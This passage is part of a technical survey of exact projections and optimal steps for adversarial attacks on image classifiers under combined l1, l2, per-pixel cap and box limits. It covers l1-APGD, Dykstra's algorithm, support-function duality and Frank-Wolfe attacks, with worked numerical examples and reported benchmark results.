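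| $v = (3,1)$, $c = 1$ | l1 ball, then cap | Cap, then l1 ball | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 2$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $B = 1.5$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.75, 0.75)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ |

Projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping to the cap uses the same operations as the exact formula, a soft threshold followed by a clip, but it chooses $\lambda$ so that the budget holds before clipping instead of after. This $\lambda$ is never too low, so no coordinate comes out larger in magnitude than in the exact projection, and some usually come out smaller. The two results agree if $v$ was already within the budget or if the l1 projection leaves nothing to clip. Clipping first and then projecting onto the l1 ball is exact if the clipped point is already within the budget or if $v$ needed no clipping.

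### *Mind the Box*

Before 2021, l1 attacks on images, such as Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE and the l1 version of PGD used by Maini and colleagues, projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped the pixels to valid values. This does not generally give the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein proved that the clipped point is never further from the clean image, in l1 norm, than the exact projection. It is strictly closer when the exact projection uses the whole l1 budget and clipping changes any pixel. The attack then leaves part of its budget unused and has trouble reaching some of the allowed region.

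The loss is worst when a step changes few pixels, because each change is then large and likely to push the pixel outside the box. In a simulation with random images and steps, sequential projection left the perturbation far inside the l1 ball whenever a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, while the exact projection kept it on the surface. SLIDE changes about 31 coordinates per step on CIFAR-10.

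The box also changes the steepest-ascent step, which in the l1 ball alone moves a single coordinate. Because the box limits how far each pixel can move, the best step within both sets moves coordinates in decreasing order of $|g_i|$, each as far as the box allows, until the l1 budget $\varepsilon$ is used up. If pixel values are uniformly random, each pixel can move by one half on average, so the step should change roughly $2\varepsilon$ coordinates. For $\varepsilon = 12$, the exact expected number is 24.7.

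Croce and Hein did not use this step directly, because changing about 25 coordinates at a time would be too slow for an attack of 100 iterations. Their attack, l1-APGD, moves the coordinates with the largest gradients by equal amounts. The first steps change a fifth of all coordinates and are as long as the whole budget. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts how many coordinates the best perturbation so far has changed, and sets the next steps to change two thirds as many. If that number has stopped falling, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it restores the full step length and restarts from the best point. By the end, the steps changed about $2\varepsilon$ coordinates on average, although the method does not require this.

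A second version spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of three times the budget, the next 30% in one of twice the budget, and the rest in one of the actual budget. Croce and Hein reasoned that the worst perturbations probably lie on thin faces at the edge of the allowed region, where they are hard to find from inside, but that the same points are in the interior of a larger ball.

They compared this version with SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, giving each attack 100 iterations and a budget of 12. On 11 of the networks, l1-APGD reduced accuracy further than SLIDE did, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points (median 5.3). For instance, an l1-trained network had 66.6% accuracy under SLIDE and 61.3% under l1-APGD. The exception was a network with misleading gradients, on which a gradient-free search beat both attacks.

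The projection accounts for only part of this gap, because the two attacks also differ in their steps and schedules. In a separate comparison on two networks, Croce and Hein ran each attack with both projections. The exact projection helped in almost every case, but it helped the two older attacks only slightly and l1-APGD much more, particularly on a network trained against l2 attacks. It therefore seems to help most when the rest of the attack can use the extra room. It adds little to the running time. A full attack on 1,000 images took 27 seconds, compared with 25 for SLIDE.

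Better l1 attacks lowered several published robustness figures. The network that Maini and colleagues trained against all three norms had a reported l1 accuracy of 53.0%, which fell to 46.5% under a new l1 version of AutoAttack. This version combines l1-APGD with two losses, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Clipping to the box worked poorly for Square Attack too, so its l1 version triples the size of each candidate perturbation and then projects it exactly.

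l1-APGD also made l1 adversarial training workable. When Croce and Hein trained a network with ten steps of SLIDE, it stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under l1-APGD dropped to nearly zero partway through training. Training with ten steps of l1-APGD avoided this drop and gave 60.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations are all about equally sparse, so the network becomes robust only to that kind, but they did not settle the question. In 2026 l1-APGD was still a standard baseline, and Shirian and colleagues added their cap to it by replacing only the projection.

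### When the order does not matter: l-infinity and l2 with the box

For an l-infinity ball and the box, sequential projection is exact in either order, because both sets limit each coordinate separately and the problem reduces to clipping a number to two overlapping intervals. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove this from a more general theorem that, for functions of one variable, minimising with a convex penalty and then clipping to an interval gives the same answer as minimising with that penalty over the interval. The theorem also justifies the clip after the soft threshold in the l1 projection. But it holds for a fixed Lagrange multiplier, so it doesn't make sequential projection onto the l1 ball and the box exact, because that method uses the wrong multiplier.

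Because the l2 ball limits the coordinates jointly, projecting onto the box and the ball in sequence again doesn't give the exact projection in general. Liang and colleagues show this for both orders, though either one gives an allowed point. In their experiments, projecting onto the box first came much closer to the exact answer than projecting onto the ball first, and AutoAttack uses the box-first order.

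They don't give an exact method, but the Lagrangian argument supplies one. A price on the squared l2 norm multiplies every coordinate by the same factor $s$ between 0 and 1, so the projection is

$$z_i = \mathrm{clip}(s\,v_i,\ \ell_i,\ u_i),$$

where $s$ is the largest factor that keeps the l2 norm within the radius. Bisection finds it at a cost of one pass over the coordinates per step. With $v = (3,1)$, a cap of 1 and an l2 radius of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, the factor is 0.5 and the projection is $(1, 0.5)$. Clipping and then rescaling would give $(0.79, 0.79)$, while rescaling and then clipping would give $(1, 0.35)$. In this small example AutoAttack's order is the worse of the two, so its advantage must depend on the perturbations that arise in practice.

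The formulas also combine to handle an l1 budget, an l2 radius, a cap and the box together. The projection soft-thresholds each coordinate by $\lambda$, multiplies it by $s$ and clips it. For any fixed $\lambda$, an inner bisection finds the $s$ that satisfies the l2 limit. With $s$ readjusted for each $\lambda$, the l1 norm still never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so an outer bisection can find $\lambda$. The attack of Tran and colleagues lacks this joint projection.

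### l1 with l2

Without a cap or a box, projecting $v$ onto the intersection of an l1 ball of radius $B$ and an l2 ball of radius $r$ needs only one search. If the projection onto either ball alone also lies in the other, it is the answer. Otherwise both constraints are active, and the answer is $v$ soft-thresholded by some $\lambda$ and rescaled to length $r$. Rescaling does not change the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm, so the search is for the $\lambda$ that gives the thresholded vector a ratio of $t = B/r$.

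For $v = (3,1)$, $B = 1.24$ and $r = 1$, the threshold is $3/17$, or about 0.18, and the projection is $(0.96, 0.28)$. Projecting onto the l1 ball and then the l2 ball gives $(1, 0)$, and the reverse order gives about $(0.94, 0.30)$. Both of these points lie in the shared region, but they are further from $v$ than the projection is.

Liu, Wang and Song (2019), in *A unified approach for projections onto the intersection of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$*, replace the ratio with

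$$\phi(\lambda) = \|(v-\lambda)^+\|_1^2 - t^2\,\|(v-\lambda)^+\|_2^2,$$

where $v$ has non-negative entries and $(v-\lambda)^+$ subtracts $\lambda$ from each of them, stopping at zero. Between two neighbouring values of the entries of $v$, this function is a quadratic, so once the search has found the right interval, a formula gives the root. The search can use bisection, secant steps or Newton steps, and does not have to sort the entries. The worst-case cost is of order $d \log d$, but in practice it grows in proportion to $d$.

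Liu and colleagues also found that a 2012 theorem, covered below, is false as stated. According to the theorem, the ratio always falls as $\lambda$ rises and equals $t$ at exactly one point. But for $v = (1, 0)$, the ratio is 1 at every threshold below 1, so it never reaches a target of 1.2. For $v = (1, 1, 0)$, it is $\sqrt2$ at each of these thresholds, so they all work if the target is $\sqrt2$. Neither example breaks the algorithm built on the theorem, because preliminary checks catch both cases before the search begins. With $r = 1$, the first vector already satisfies both limits, and projecting the second onto the l2 ball alone gives the right answer.

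### l1 with group norms

That theorem comes from Su, Yu and Li (2012), in *Efficient Euclidean Projections onto the Intersection of Norm Balls*, which covers a more general problem. They divide the coordinates into $g$ groups, such as patches of an image, and limit both the ordinary l1 norm and the sum of the groups' own norms. The limit on the sum encourages whole groups to stay at zero, while the l1 limit also encourages zeros inside the nonzero groups. The limit on the sum is looser than a separate radius for every group, because one group's norm can be larger when the others' are smaller.

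If the group norm is l2, the projection first subtracts $\lambda_2$ from the magnitude of every coordinate, stopping at zero, to enforce the l1 limit. It then shortens each group's vector by $\lambda_1$, again stopping at zero, to enforce the group limit. For each trial value of $\lambda_2$, the algorithm sorts the groups by length and adds them one at a time, longest first, until it finds a consistent $\lambda_1$. It then checks the l1 norm of the result and bisects on $\lambda_2$. If the group norm is l-infinity, the projection caps the magnitudes in each group instead of shortening its vector, and each step of the search takes more computation.

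| Limits | What happens to each coordinate | Cost of the exact projection |
|---|---|---|
| cap and box | clip | $O(d)$ |
| l1 and box, with or without a cap | soft threshold, clip | $O(d \log d)$ with sorting, or $O(d)$ per bisection step |
| l2 and box, with or without a cap | rescale, clip | $O(d)$ per bisection step |
| l1 and l2 | soft threshold, rescale | $O(d \log d)$ at worst, about $O(d)$ in practice |
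| l1 and sum of group l2 norms | soft threshold, shorten its group | $O(d + g \log g)$ per bisection step |
| l1 and sum of group l-infinity norms | soft threshold, cut to its group's ceiling | $O(d \log d)$ per bisection step |

### Dykstra's algorithm

Each method in the table relies on the structure of particular sets. Dykstra's algorithm, which Richard Dykstra published in 1983, works for any number of closed convex sets that share at least one point, as long as one can project onto each set separately.

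Simply repeating the sequential projections would not help. In the first example above they stopped at $(1, 0)$, which satisfies both limits, so further rounds leave it where it is. Dykstra's algorithm instead keeps a correction $p_i$ for each set, which records how far the last projection onto that set moved the point. All corrections start at zero. At each visit to set $i$, the algorithm

1. adds the old correction back, $w = z + p_i$;
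2. projects the result, $z = P_i(w)$;
3. stores the new correction, $p_i = w - z$.

The table shows the example with $v = (3,1)$, a budget of 1.5 and a cap of 1, for which the exact answer is $(1, 0.5)$.

| Cycle | After the cap | After the l1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.75, 0.75)$ |
| 2 | $(1, 0.75)$ | $(0.875, 0.625)$ |
| 3 | $(1, 0.625)$ | $(0.9375, 0.5625)$ |

The first cycle is ordinary sequential projection. At the start of the second, the algorithm adds back the 2 that the cap removed from the first coordinate, giving $(2.75, 0.75)$. This restores the information, lost in clipping, that $v$ changes the first coordinate much more than the second. The error then halves with every cycle.

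After every step, the current point and all the corrections add up to $v$. In this example the corrections approach $(1.5, 0)$ for the cap and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the l1 ball. Both entries of the second equal the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda = 0.5$ that the exact method finds directly, so Dykstra's algorithm also solves for the multipliers, though more slowly. One can leave out the corrections and still reach the nearest point only when every set is a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane.

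If the algorithm stops early, the point is guaranteed to satisfy only the last constraint applied. For example, after the cap step in the second cycle, the l1 norm is 1.75, which exceeds the budget. For norm balls centred at zero and the box, one final pass of ordinary sequential projection makes the point satisfy all the constraints again.

The number of cycles is hard to predict. With 1,000 coordinates in 100 groups, Su and colleagues needed an average of 692 iterations if they projected onto the l1 ball first and 3,460 if they projected onto the group ball first. Their own method needed a few dozen bisection steps. They also timed the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a related method that splits a problem into simpler parts, and a commercial interior-point solver. These are the average times in milliseconds when both limits were active:

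| Groups | Coordinates | Dykstra | ADMM | Interior point | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 397 | 54 | 9.1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 171 | 79 | 383 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 28,100 | 17,200 | 4,460 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,700,000 | 600,000 | 30,100 | 492 |

In the last row, Dykstra's algorithm took about 28 minutes for a projection that the specialised method finished in half a second. The test was hard, however, because the coordinates ranged up to 1,000 in size while the radii were 5 and 6, and Dykstra's algorithm ran until successive points differed by less than a billionth. Dykstra's algorithm would probably take fewer cycles in an attack, because a PGD step usually lands only slightly outside the allowed region and less precision is enough.

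Dykstra's algorithm is most useful when no specialised method exists, as with Wasserstein attacks. In these attacks, the size of a perturbation is the amount of brightness moved between pixels times the distance it moves. The attacker chooses a table $\Pi$, where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. No entry may be negative, each row must add up to the original brightness of its pixel, the perturbation's size must stay within a limit, and no pixel may end up brighter than 1. Projecting onto all of these conditions together is difficult, but projecting onto each one alone is easy. The rows need the same kind of sorting as the l1 ball, while the size limit only requires subtracting a multiple of the distance table. The number of entries in $\Pi$ is a bigger obstacle, since a complete table for 3,072 coordinates has more than nine million. Allowing brightness to move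 only to nearby pixels makes the table far smaller.

Poisoning attacks, which alter the training data instead of the test input, can lead to similar problems. The attacker might have to keep each altered example within an l1 budget, a cap and the range of valid values, and also keep the total change to the dataset below some l2 radius. Dykstra's algorithm can handle this dataset-wide limit with one more projection per cycle and no new derivation. The algorithm's guarantee requires every set to be convex, so it doesn't cover a limit on the number of changed pixels.

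## The worst perturbation of a linear model and its dual norm

In a linear model, a perturbation $\delta$ closes the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong one by exactly $\langle g, \delta\rangle$, where $g$ is the gradient of the wrong score minus the correct one. In a neural network, the same product with the loss gradient approximates the rise in the loss when $\delta$ is small. In both cases, an attacker who must satisfy several limits wants to solve

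$$\sigma_S(g) = \max_{\delta \in S}\ \langle g, \delta\rangle,$$

where $S$ is the intersection of the balls. As a function of $g$, this maximum is the support function of $S$. For a single ball of radius $\varepsilon$, it equals $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $g$. For an intersection, the answer combines the dual norms of the separate balls.

### Splitting the gradient between the balls

Suppose $\delta$ must lie in two convex sets, $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$. Split the gradient into two parts, $g = g_1 + g_2$, in any way at all. Every allowed $\delta$ then satisfies

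$$\langle g, \delta\rangle = \langle g_1, \delta\rangle + \langle g_2, \delta\rangle \le \sigma_{\Omega_1}(g_1) + \sigma_{\Omega_2}(g_2),$$

so every split gives an upper bound on what the attacker can gain. The lowest of these bounds is the infimal convolution of the two support functions, and it is exact:

$$\sigma_{\Omega_1 \cap \Omega_2}(g) = \min_{g_1 + g_2 = g}\ \big[\sigma_{\Omega_1}(g_1) + \sigma_{\Omega_2}(g_2)\big].$$

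The gradient can be written as a sum of two parts, one for each ball. Each part contributes the ball's radius times the part's size in the dual of that ball's norm. The smallest total over all such splits is the attacker's largest gain under both limits.

Mordukhovich and Nam (2016), in *Extremality of Convex Sets with Some Applications*, prove the identity when one of the sets is bounded and the differences $u - w$, with $u$ in $\Omega_1$ and $w$ in $\Omega_2$, contain a neighbourhood of zero. Norm balls centred at zero meet both conditions. A norm ball and the box also meet them, even if some pixels are already at 0 or 1, because the box always contains $\delta = 0$ and the ball contains a neighbourhood of zero.

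Otherwise, a best split may not exist. For example, the discs of radius 1 centred at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ share only the origin, so the attacker's gain is zero. For $g = (0,1)$, some splits give upper bounds on this gain that are arbitrarily close to zero, but no split gives exactly zero.

The inequality above is half of the proof. The other half has to find a split that costs no more than $\alpha = \sigma_{\Omega_1\cap\Omega_2}(g)$. Mordukhovich and Nam add one dimension, which one can picture as height. The first solid contains every point over $\Omega_1$ at height zero or above. The second contains every point $w$ of $\Omega_2$ at heights up to $\langle g, w\rangle - \alpha$. Over the intersection this height is never positive, so raising the first solid by any amount, however small, pulls the two apart. A hyperplane therefore separates them, which means that some vector $p$ and number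 $\beta$, not both zero, satisfy

$$\langle p, u\rangle - \beta s \le \langle p, w\rangle - \beta t$$

for every $(u, s)$ in the first solid and $(w, t)$ in the second. Since $s$ can be as large as one likes, $\beta$ can't be negative. If $\beta$ were zero, $\langle p, u - w\rangle$ would never be positive, which is impossible because the differences $u - w$ point in every direction. So $\beta$ is positive, and rescaling makes it 1. Setting $s = 0$ and $t = \langle g, w\rangle - \alpha$ gives

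$$\langle p, u\rangle + \langle g - p, w\rangle \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } u \in \Omega_1,\ w \in \Omega_2.$$

The split $g_1 = p$, $g_2 = g - p$ therefore costs at most $\alpha$, which completes the proof.

For two norm balls with radii $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the value of splitting the gradient into $g_1 + g_2$ is $\varepsilon_1$ times the first dual norm of $g_1$ plus $\varepsilon_2$ times the second dual norm of $g_2$. With three or more balls, the gradient splits into one part per ball.

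### An l1 budget with a cap

Under an l1 budget $B$ and a cap $c$, each unit of budget spent on coordinate $i$ gains $|g_i|$. The attacker should therefore spend it where $|g_i|$ is largest, move to the next coordinate when the first reaches the cap, and stop when the budget runs out. Let $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_d$ be the sorted magnitudes of $g$, and let $m$ be $B/c$ rounded down. If $B < dc$, the attack changes the top $m$ coordinates by $c$, spends the remaining $B - mc$ on the next one, and gains

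$$c\,(a_1 + \dots + a_m) + (B - mc)\,a_{m+1}.$$

If $B \ge dc$, every coordinate moves by $c$ and the gain is $c\,\|g\|_1$.

The identity confirms that no allowed perturbation does better. The part of the gradient charged to the budget costs $B$ times its largest entry, and the part charged to the cap costs $c$ times the sum of its entries' magnitudes. Once one fixes the largest entry of the first part at $\lambda$, the cheapest choice is to cut every entry of $g$ down to at most $\lambda$ in magnitude and charge only the excess to the cap. The search for a split is therefore a search for one number:

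$$\sigma_S(g) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[B\lambda + c\sum_i \max(|g_i| - \lambda,\ 0)\Big].$$

Setting $\lambda = a_{m+1}$ gives exactly the gain of the attack.

For example, take $g = (4, 3, 2, 1)$, $B = 2$ and $c = 0.8$. The attack fills the first two coordinates and spends the last 0.4 of the budget on the third. The perturbation is $(0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0)$, and it gains $3.2 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 6.4$. The splits for five values of $\lambda$ are:

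| $\lambda$ | Charged to the budget | Charged to the cap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,0,0,0)$ | $(4,3,2,1)$ | 8.0 |
| 1 | $(1,1,1,1)$ | $(3,2,1,0)$ | 6.8 |
| 2 | $(2,2,2,1)$ | $(2,1,0,0)$ | 6.4 |
| 3 | $(3,3,2,1)$ | $(1,0,0,0)$ | 6.8 |
| 4 | $(4,3,2,1)$ | $(0,0,0,0)$ | 8.0 |

At $\lambda = 2$, the total is $2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 6.4$, which matches the attack's gain. The total comes entirely from the cap in the first row and entirely from the budget in the last, so these rows give the gains of the two single-norm attacks, which both happen to be 8 here.

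We can also use a split to prove that a linear classifier is robust. The classifier from earlier has a score gap of 0.66 and a gradient of $(0.6, -0.3, 0.2, 0)$. With $B = 1.2$ and $c = 0.7$, the threshold $\lambda = 0.3$ leaves an excess of 0.3 on the first coordinate and none elsewhere. A perturbation within both limits can therefore reduce the gap by at most $1.2 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.57$, which is too little to close it. The same formula turns robust training of linear models into ordinary training with an extra penalty, which a later section covers.

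If the budget is a whole multiple of the cap, $B = Kc$, the gain is $c$ times the sum of the $K$ largest magnitudes. Pokutta, Spiegel and Zimmer (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Training with Frank-Wolfe*, call the allowed set the K-sparse polytope. Its corners are the vectors with exactly $K$ non-zero entries, each equal to $c$ or $-c$. They call the sum of the $K$ largest magnitudes the K-norm and describe its unit ball as the convex hull of an l1 ball of radius 1 and an l-infinity ball of radius $1/K$. The unit ball of the dual norm of an intersection of balls is thus the convex hull of a union of balls, the other kind of set discussed earlier.

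Adding the box changes only how far each coordinate can move, which becomes the smaller of $c$ and the distance to the edge of the box in the direction of its gradient. In a completely black image, for instance, the attacker skips every pixel with a negative gradient, because those pixels cannot get darker. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) gives the corresponding rule for a K-sparse polytope restricted to non-negative vectors.

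### An l2 radius with a cap

An l2 limit rewards spreading the change, because the cost of moving a coordinate rises with the square of the distance. With a price of $\mu/2$ on the squared l2 norm, the attacker chooses the size $t$ of each change to maximise $|g_i|\,t - \tfrac{\mu}{2}t^2$ between 0 and $c$. The best $t$ is $|g_i|/\mu$, or $c$ if that is smaller. Writing $s = 1/\mu$, the attack scales the gradient and clips it:

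$$\delta_i = \mathrm{clip}(s\,g_i,\ -c,\ c).$$

The l2 norm of $\delta$ never falls as $s$ rises, so a one-dimensional search finds the $s$ that brings it to the radius $R$. Sorting can replace the search. If the $k$ coordinates with the largest gradients reach the cap, then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 - kc^2}{a_{k+1}^2 + \dots + a_d^2}},$$

and the right $k$ is the smallest for which $s\,a_{k+1} \le c$. If $R$ is so large that every coordinate with a non-zero gradient can reach the cap, the attack moves them all by $c$ and the radius is inactive.

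With $g = (4,3,2,1)$, $c = 0.8$ and $R = 1.2$, only the first coordinate reaches the cap, and $s$ is about 0.239. The perturbation is $(0.8, 0.72, 0.48, 0.24)$, with a gain of 6.55. The plain l2 step would move the first coordinate by 0.88, and clipping that to 0.8 leaves a gain of only 6.27, because the other three coordinates don't increase to use the rest of the radius.

Splitting $g$ into two parts again confirms the optimum. The first part is the excess of each $|g_i|$ over $c/s \approx 3.35$, and the second is the rest. The cap limits the first part's contribution to $0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52$, and the l2 ball limits the second's to $1.2 \times 5.02 = 6.02$. Up to rounding, these add to the same total of 6.55. If there is also an l1 budget, the same argument gives the optimal perturbation by soft-thresholding $g$, scaling the result, and then clipping it.

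### The K-functional

The same splitting problem appears in interpolation theory, which studies the spaces that lie between two normed spaces. Its main tool is the K-functional. *A generalized version of Holmstedt's formula for the K-functional* (Ahmed, Fiorenza and Gogatishvili, 2024) defines this as the least value of $\|f_0\|_{A_0} + t\,\|f_1\|_{A_1}$ over all ways of writing $f = f_0 + f_1$. The number $t$ weights the second norm relative to the first.

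For an l2 radius $R$ with a cap $c$, the attacker's best gain is the minimum of $c\,\|g'\|_1 + R\,\|g''\|_2$ over all splits $g = g' + g''$. This equals $c\,K_{1,2}(g, R/c)$, where $K_{1,2}$ is the K-functional for l1 and l2. If an l1 budget replaces the l2 radius, the K-functional is the one for l1 and l-infinity, which equals the sum of the largest magnitudes in $g$.

For l1 and l2 there is a convenient approximation, which Montgomery-Smith, in *The Distribution of Non-Commutative Rademacher Series*, attributes to Tord Holmstedt:

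$$K_{1,2}(g, t) \approx \sum_{i \le t^2} a_i + t\,\Big(\sum_{i > t^2} a_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $t^2 = R^2/c^2$ is the number of coordinates that the attacker could move to the cap before using up the radius. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, $t^2$ is about 254. The approximation lets the attacker use the full radius twice, once on the largest 254 entries and once on all the others.

The right-hand side is the value of one particular split, so it never underestimates the gain. If $t^2$ is a whole number, it is also at most twice the exact value, because neither of its two terms then exceeds that value. An allowed attack then always achieves the first term. The second term is the gain from using the whole radius on the smaller entries, in proportion to their gradients. If that attack respects the cap, it is allowed, and if it doesn't, the second term is smaller than the first. In the example above,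 where $t^2 = 2.25$, the formula gives 8.28 instead of 6.55, so it is better suited to rough estimates than to running an attack.

Montgomery-Smith uses the K-functional to describe sums of fixed numbers with random signs, and the result applies to random noise. If noise changes every coordinate by $c$, up or down at random, the gain is $c$ times the sum of the entries of $g$ with random signs. The theorem implies that, up to constant factors, the probability that this gain reaches the worst case for l2 radius $R$ and coordinate cap $c$ shrinks exponentially in $R^2/c^2$. This holds even though the noise's l2 norm can be far above $R$. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't give an actual probability.

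### The steepest-ascent step

The perturbation that maximises $\langle g, \delta\rangle$ over $S$, scaled down to the desired length, is the steepest-ascent step for a joint constraint. The usual single-norm steps point elsewhere. In the example with $B = 2$ and $c = 0.8$, projecting each full-size step exactly onto the allowed set gives:

| Step from the clean image | After projection | Gain |
|---|---|---|
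| Sign step, $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ | 5.0 |
| Single-coordinate step, $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0, 0, 0)$ | 3.2 |
| Joint step, $(0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0)$ | unchanged | 6.4 |

The sign step changes the weakest coordinate as much as the strongest, while the single-coordinate step leaves most of the budget unused. With a budget of 12 and a cap of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the joint step changes 383 coordinates. It therefore avoids the slow progress that kept Croce and Hein from using the best step for the box alone.

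An attacker with an exact projection can get the joint step without any new code. Projecting $tg$ onto $S$ is the same as maximising

$$\langle g, z\rangle - \frac{1}{2t}\|z\|_2^2$$

over $S$, and the second term fades as $t$ grows. A long enough step along the raw gradient, followed by the exact projection, therefore ends at the best point or as close to it as one likes. In the example, $t = 1$ is already enough.

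A poor step matters less over many iterations, because the attack recomputes the gradient and can correct for it. Shirian and colleagues change only the projection. This suits their aim of measuring how a cap affects existing attacks, but it doesn't show how much the joint step would improve them. For l1-APGD the improvement may be small, because its steps differ from the joint step mainly in how many coordinates they move.

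### The Frank-Wolfe method

The Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, uses the same linear problem but needs no projection. Starting from $\delta_0 = 0$, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient $g_t$ of the loss at $x + \delta_t$.
2. Find the allowed perturbation $v_t$ that maximises $\langle g_t, v\rangle$ over $S$.
3. Move part of the way towards it, $\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma_t)\,\delta_t + \gamma_t\,v_t$, with $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1.

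Because $S$ is convex, a weighted average of two allowed points is also allowed, so the new point stays in $S$. A common choice is $\gamma_t = 2/(t+2)$, for which the first step lands on $v_0$, or $(0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0)$ in the example. If the gradient there were $(1, 2, 3, 4)$, the next target would be $(0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8)$, and a step of $\gamma_1 = 2/3$ would lead to about $(0.27, 0.53, 0.67, 0.53)$. This point still uses the whole budget of 2, and none of its coordinates exceeds the cap.

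The support function also provides a stopping test. The Frank-Wolfe gap, $\sigma_S(g_t) - \langle g_t, \delta_t\rangle$, is the most the attacker could still gain under a linear approximation of the loss. It is zero exactly when no allowed direction raises the loss to first order. A later section covers how fast it shrinks.

Avoiding projection helps most when projection is slow to compute. For l2 and l-infinity balls, *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (2021) finds no significant advantage in avoiding it, because linear minimization and projection both have simple formulas. The joint limits here are similar, since their exact projections are already fast to compute. Frank-Wolfe still produces a different kind of path, because every iterate is an average of a few extreme points. *Efficient Quadratic Corrections for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2025) runs several variants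 on the intersection of an l1 and an l-infinity ball, but for a regression problem with 500 unknowns rather than an attack. In these runs, the solution had to combine more extreme points when $K$ was smaller.

In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) applied the method to l-infinity attacks. They replaced the current gradient with momentum, a running average of past gradients. A single iteration with $\gamma_0 = 1$ is the fast gradient sign method. Further iterations also pull the perturbation towards zero, since each one multiplies the old perturbation by $1 - \gamma_t$. On 250 ImageNet photographs with a radius of 0.05, both their attack and PGD always produced the wrong label chosen in advance. Their attack needed 4.8 iterations on average, compared with 8.7 for PGD, and its perturbations had an average l-infinity norm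 of 0.019, compared with 0.049. PGD with momentum needed 5.0 iterations, so momentum probably explains most of the gain in speed. The difference in perturbation size is real, but it doesn't matter in the maximum-loss problem, where every perturbation inside the ball is equally acceptable.

Their attack still clipped images to the box after each iteration, which would be unnecessary if the linear problem included the box. Later work extended the method to other sets. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) relies on early iterates to keep perturbations structured, and *SAIF* (2022) limits both the size and the placement of the changes.

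In December 2025, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared several versions with PGD, mainly in l1 balls. One version added momentum. Another, called away-steps Frank-Wolfe, keeps a list of the extreme points used so far and can shift weight away from the worst of them. These are their results for a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% clean accuracy, after ten iterations with an l1 radius of 64/255:

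| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Coordinates changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 | 1,305 ms |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.8 | 13 ms |
| With momentum | 92.13% | 2.0 | 13 ms |
| Away-steps | 92.10% | 2.8 | 3,895 ms (one image at a time) |

Plain Frank-Wolfe did better than PGD, and the more elaborate versions gave no clear further improvement. On a logistic regression model for handwritten digits, with an l1 radius of 0.5, one Frank-Wolfe step lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, and three steps lowered it to 87.21%. This is expected, because the model is so close to linear that the first linear step nearly solves the problem.

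The comparison is much less informative about how Frank-Wolfe would do against a good l1 version of PGD. The PGD baseline spread a radius of about 0.25 over nearly every coordinate, or about a fiftieth of a grey level each. It was therefore probably weak because its step doesn't suit the l1 ball, and the comparison did not include l1-APGD, which corrects this. The radius was also 48 times smaller than the usual 12, so all the l1 attacks had little effect. Five Frank-Wolfe steps reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer, a larger and more recent kind of network, only from 97.28% to 97.21%.

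The l1 projection cannot explain the hundredfold difference in speed either. The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and does not project onto an l1 ball, yet it took 154 ms per image on the same CIFAR-10 network, while a single Frank-Wolfe step took 1.3 ms. The difference almost disappeared on the vision transformer, where ten steps of PGD took 4.04 seconds and ten steps of Frank-Wolfe with momentum took 3.89 seconds.

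## Lagrange multipliers and the duality gap

For a linear model, each way of splitting the gradient between the norm balls gives an upper bound on the attacker's gain, and the smallest of these bounds equals the maximum gain. Lagrangian duality extends this idea to any loss, but for a neural network it usually gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### One multiplier per limit

Write $F(\delta)$ for the loss at $x+\delta$, and suppose the perturbation must satisfy $m$ limits, $\|\delta\|_{(j)} \le \varepsilon_j$, each with its own norm. The Lagrangian replaces every limit with a price $\lambda_j \ge 0$, the multiplier:

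$$L(\delta, \lambda) = F(\delta) + \sum_{j=1}^m \lambda_j\big(\varepsilon_j - \|\delta\|_{(j)}\big).$$

An attacker who exceeds radius $\varepsilon_j$ pays $\lambda_j$ for each unit of excess, and one who stays below it receives a refund at the same rate. The dual function $q(\lambda) = \max_\delta L(\delta,\lambda)$ is the most the attacker can get at those prices. If $\delta$ satisfies every limit, none of the refunds is negative, so

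$$F(\delta) \le L(\delta,\lambda) \le q(\lambda).$$

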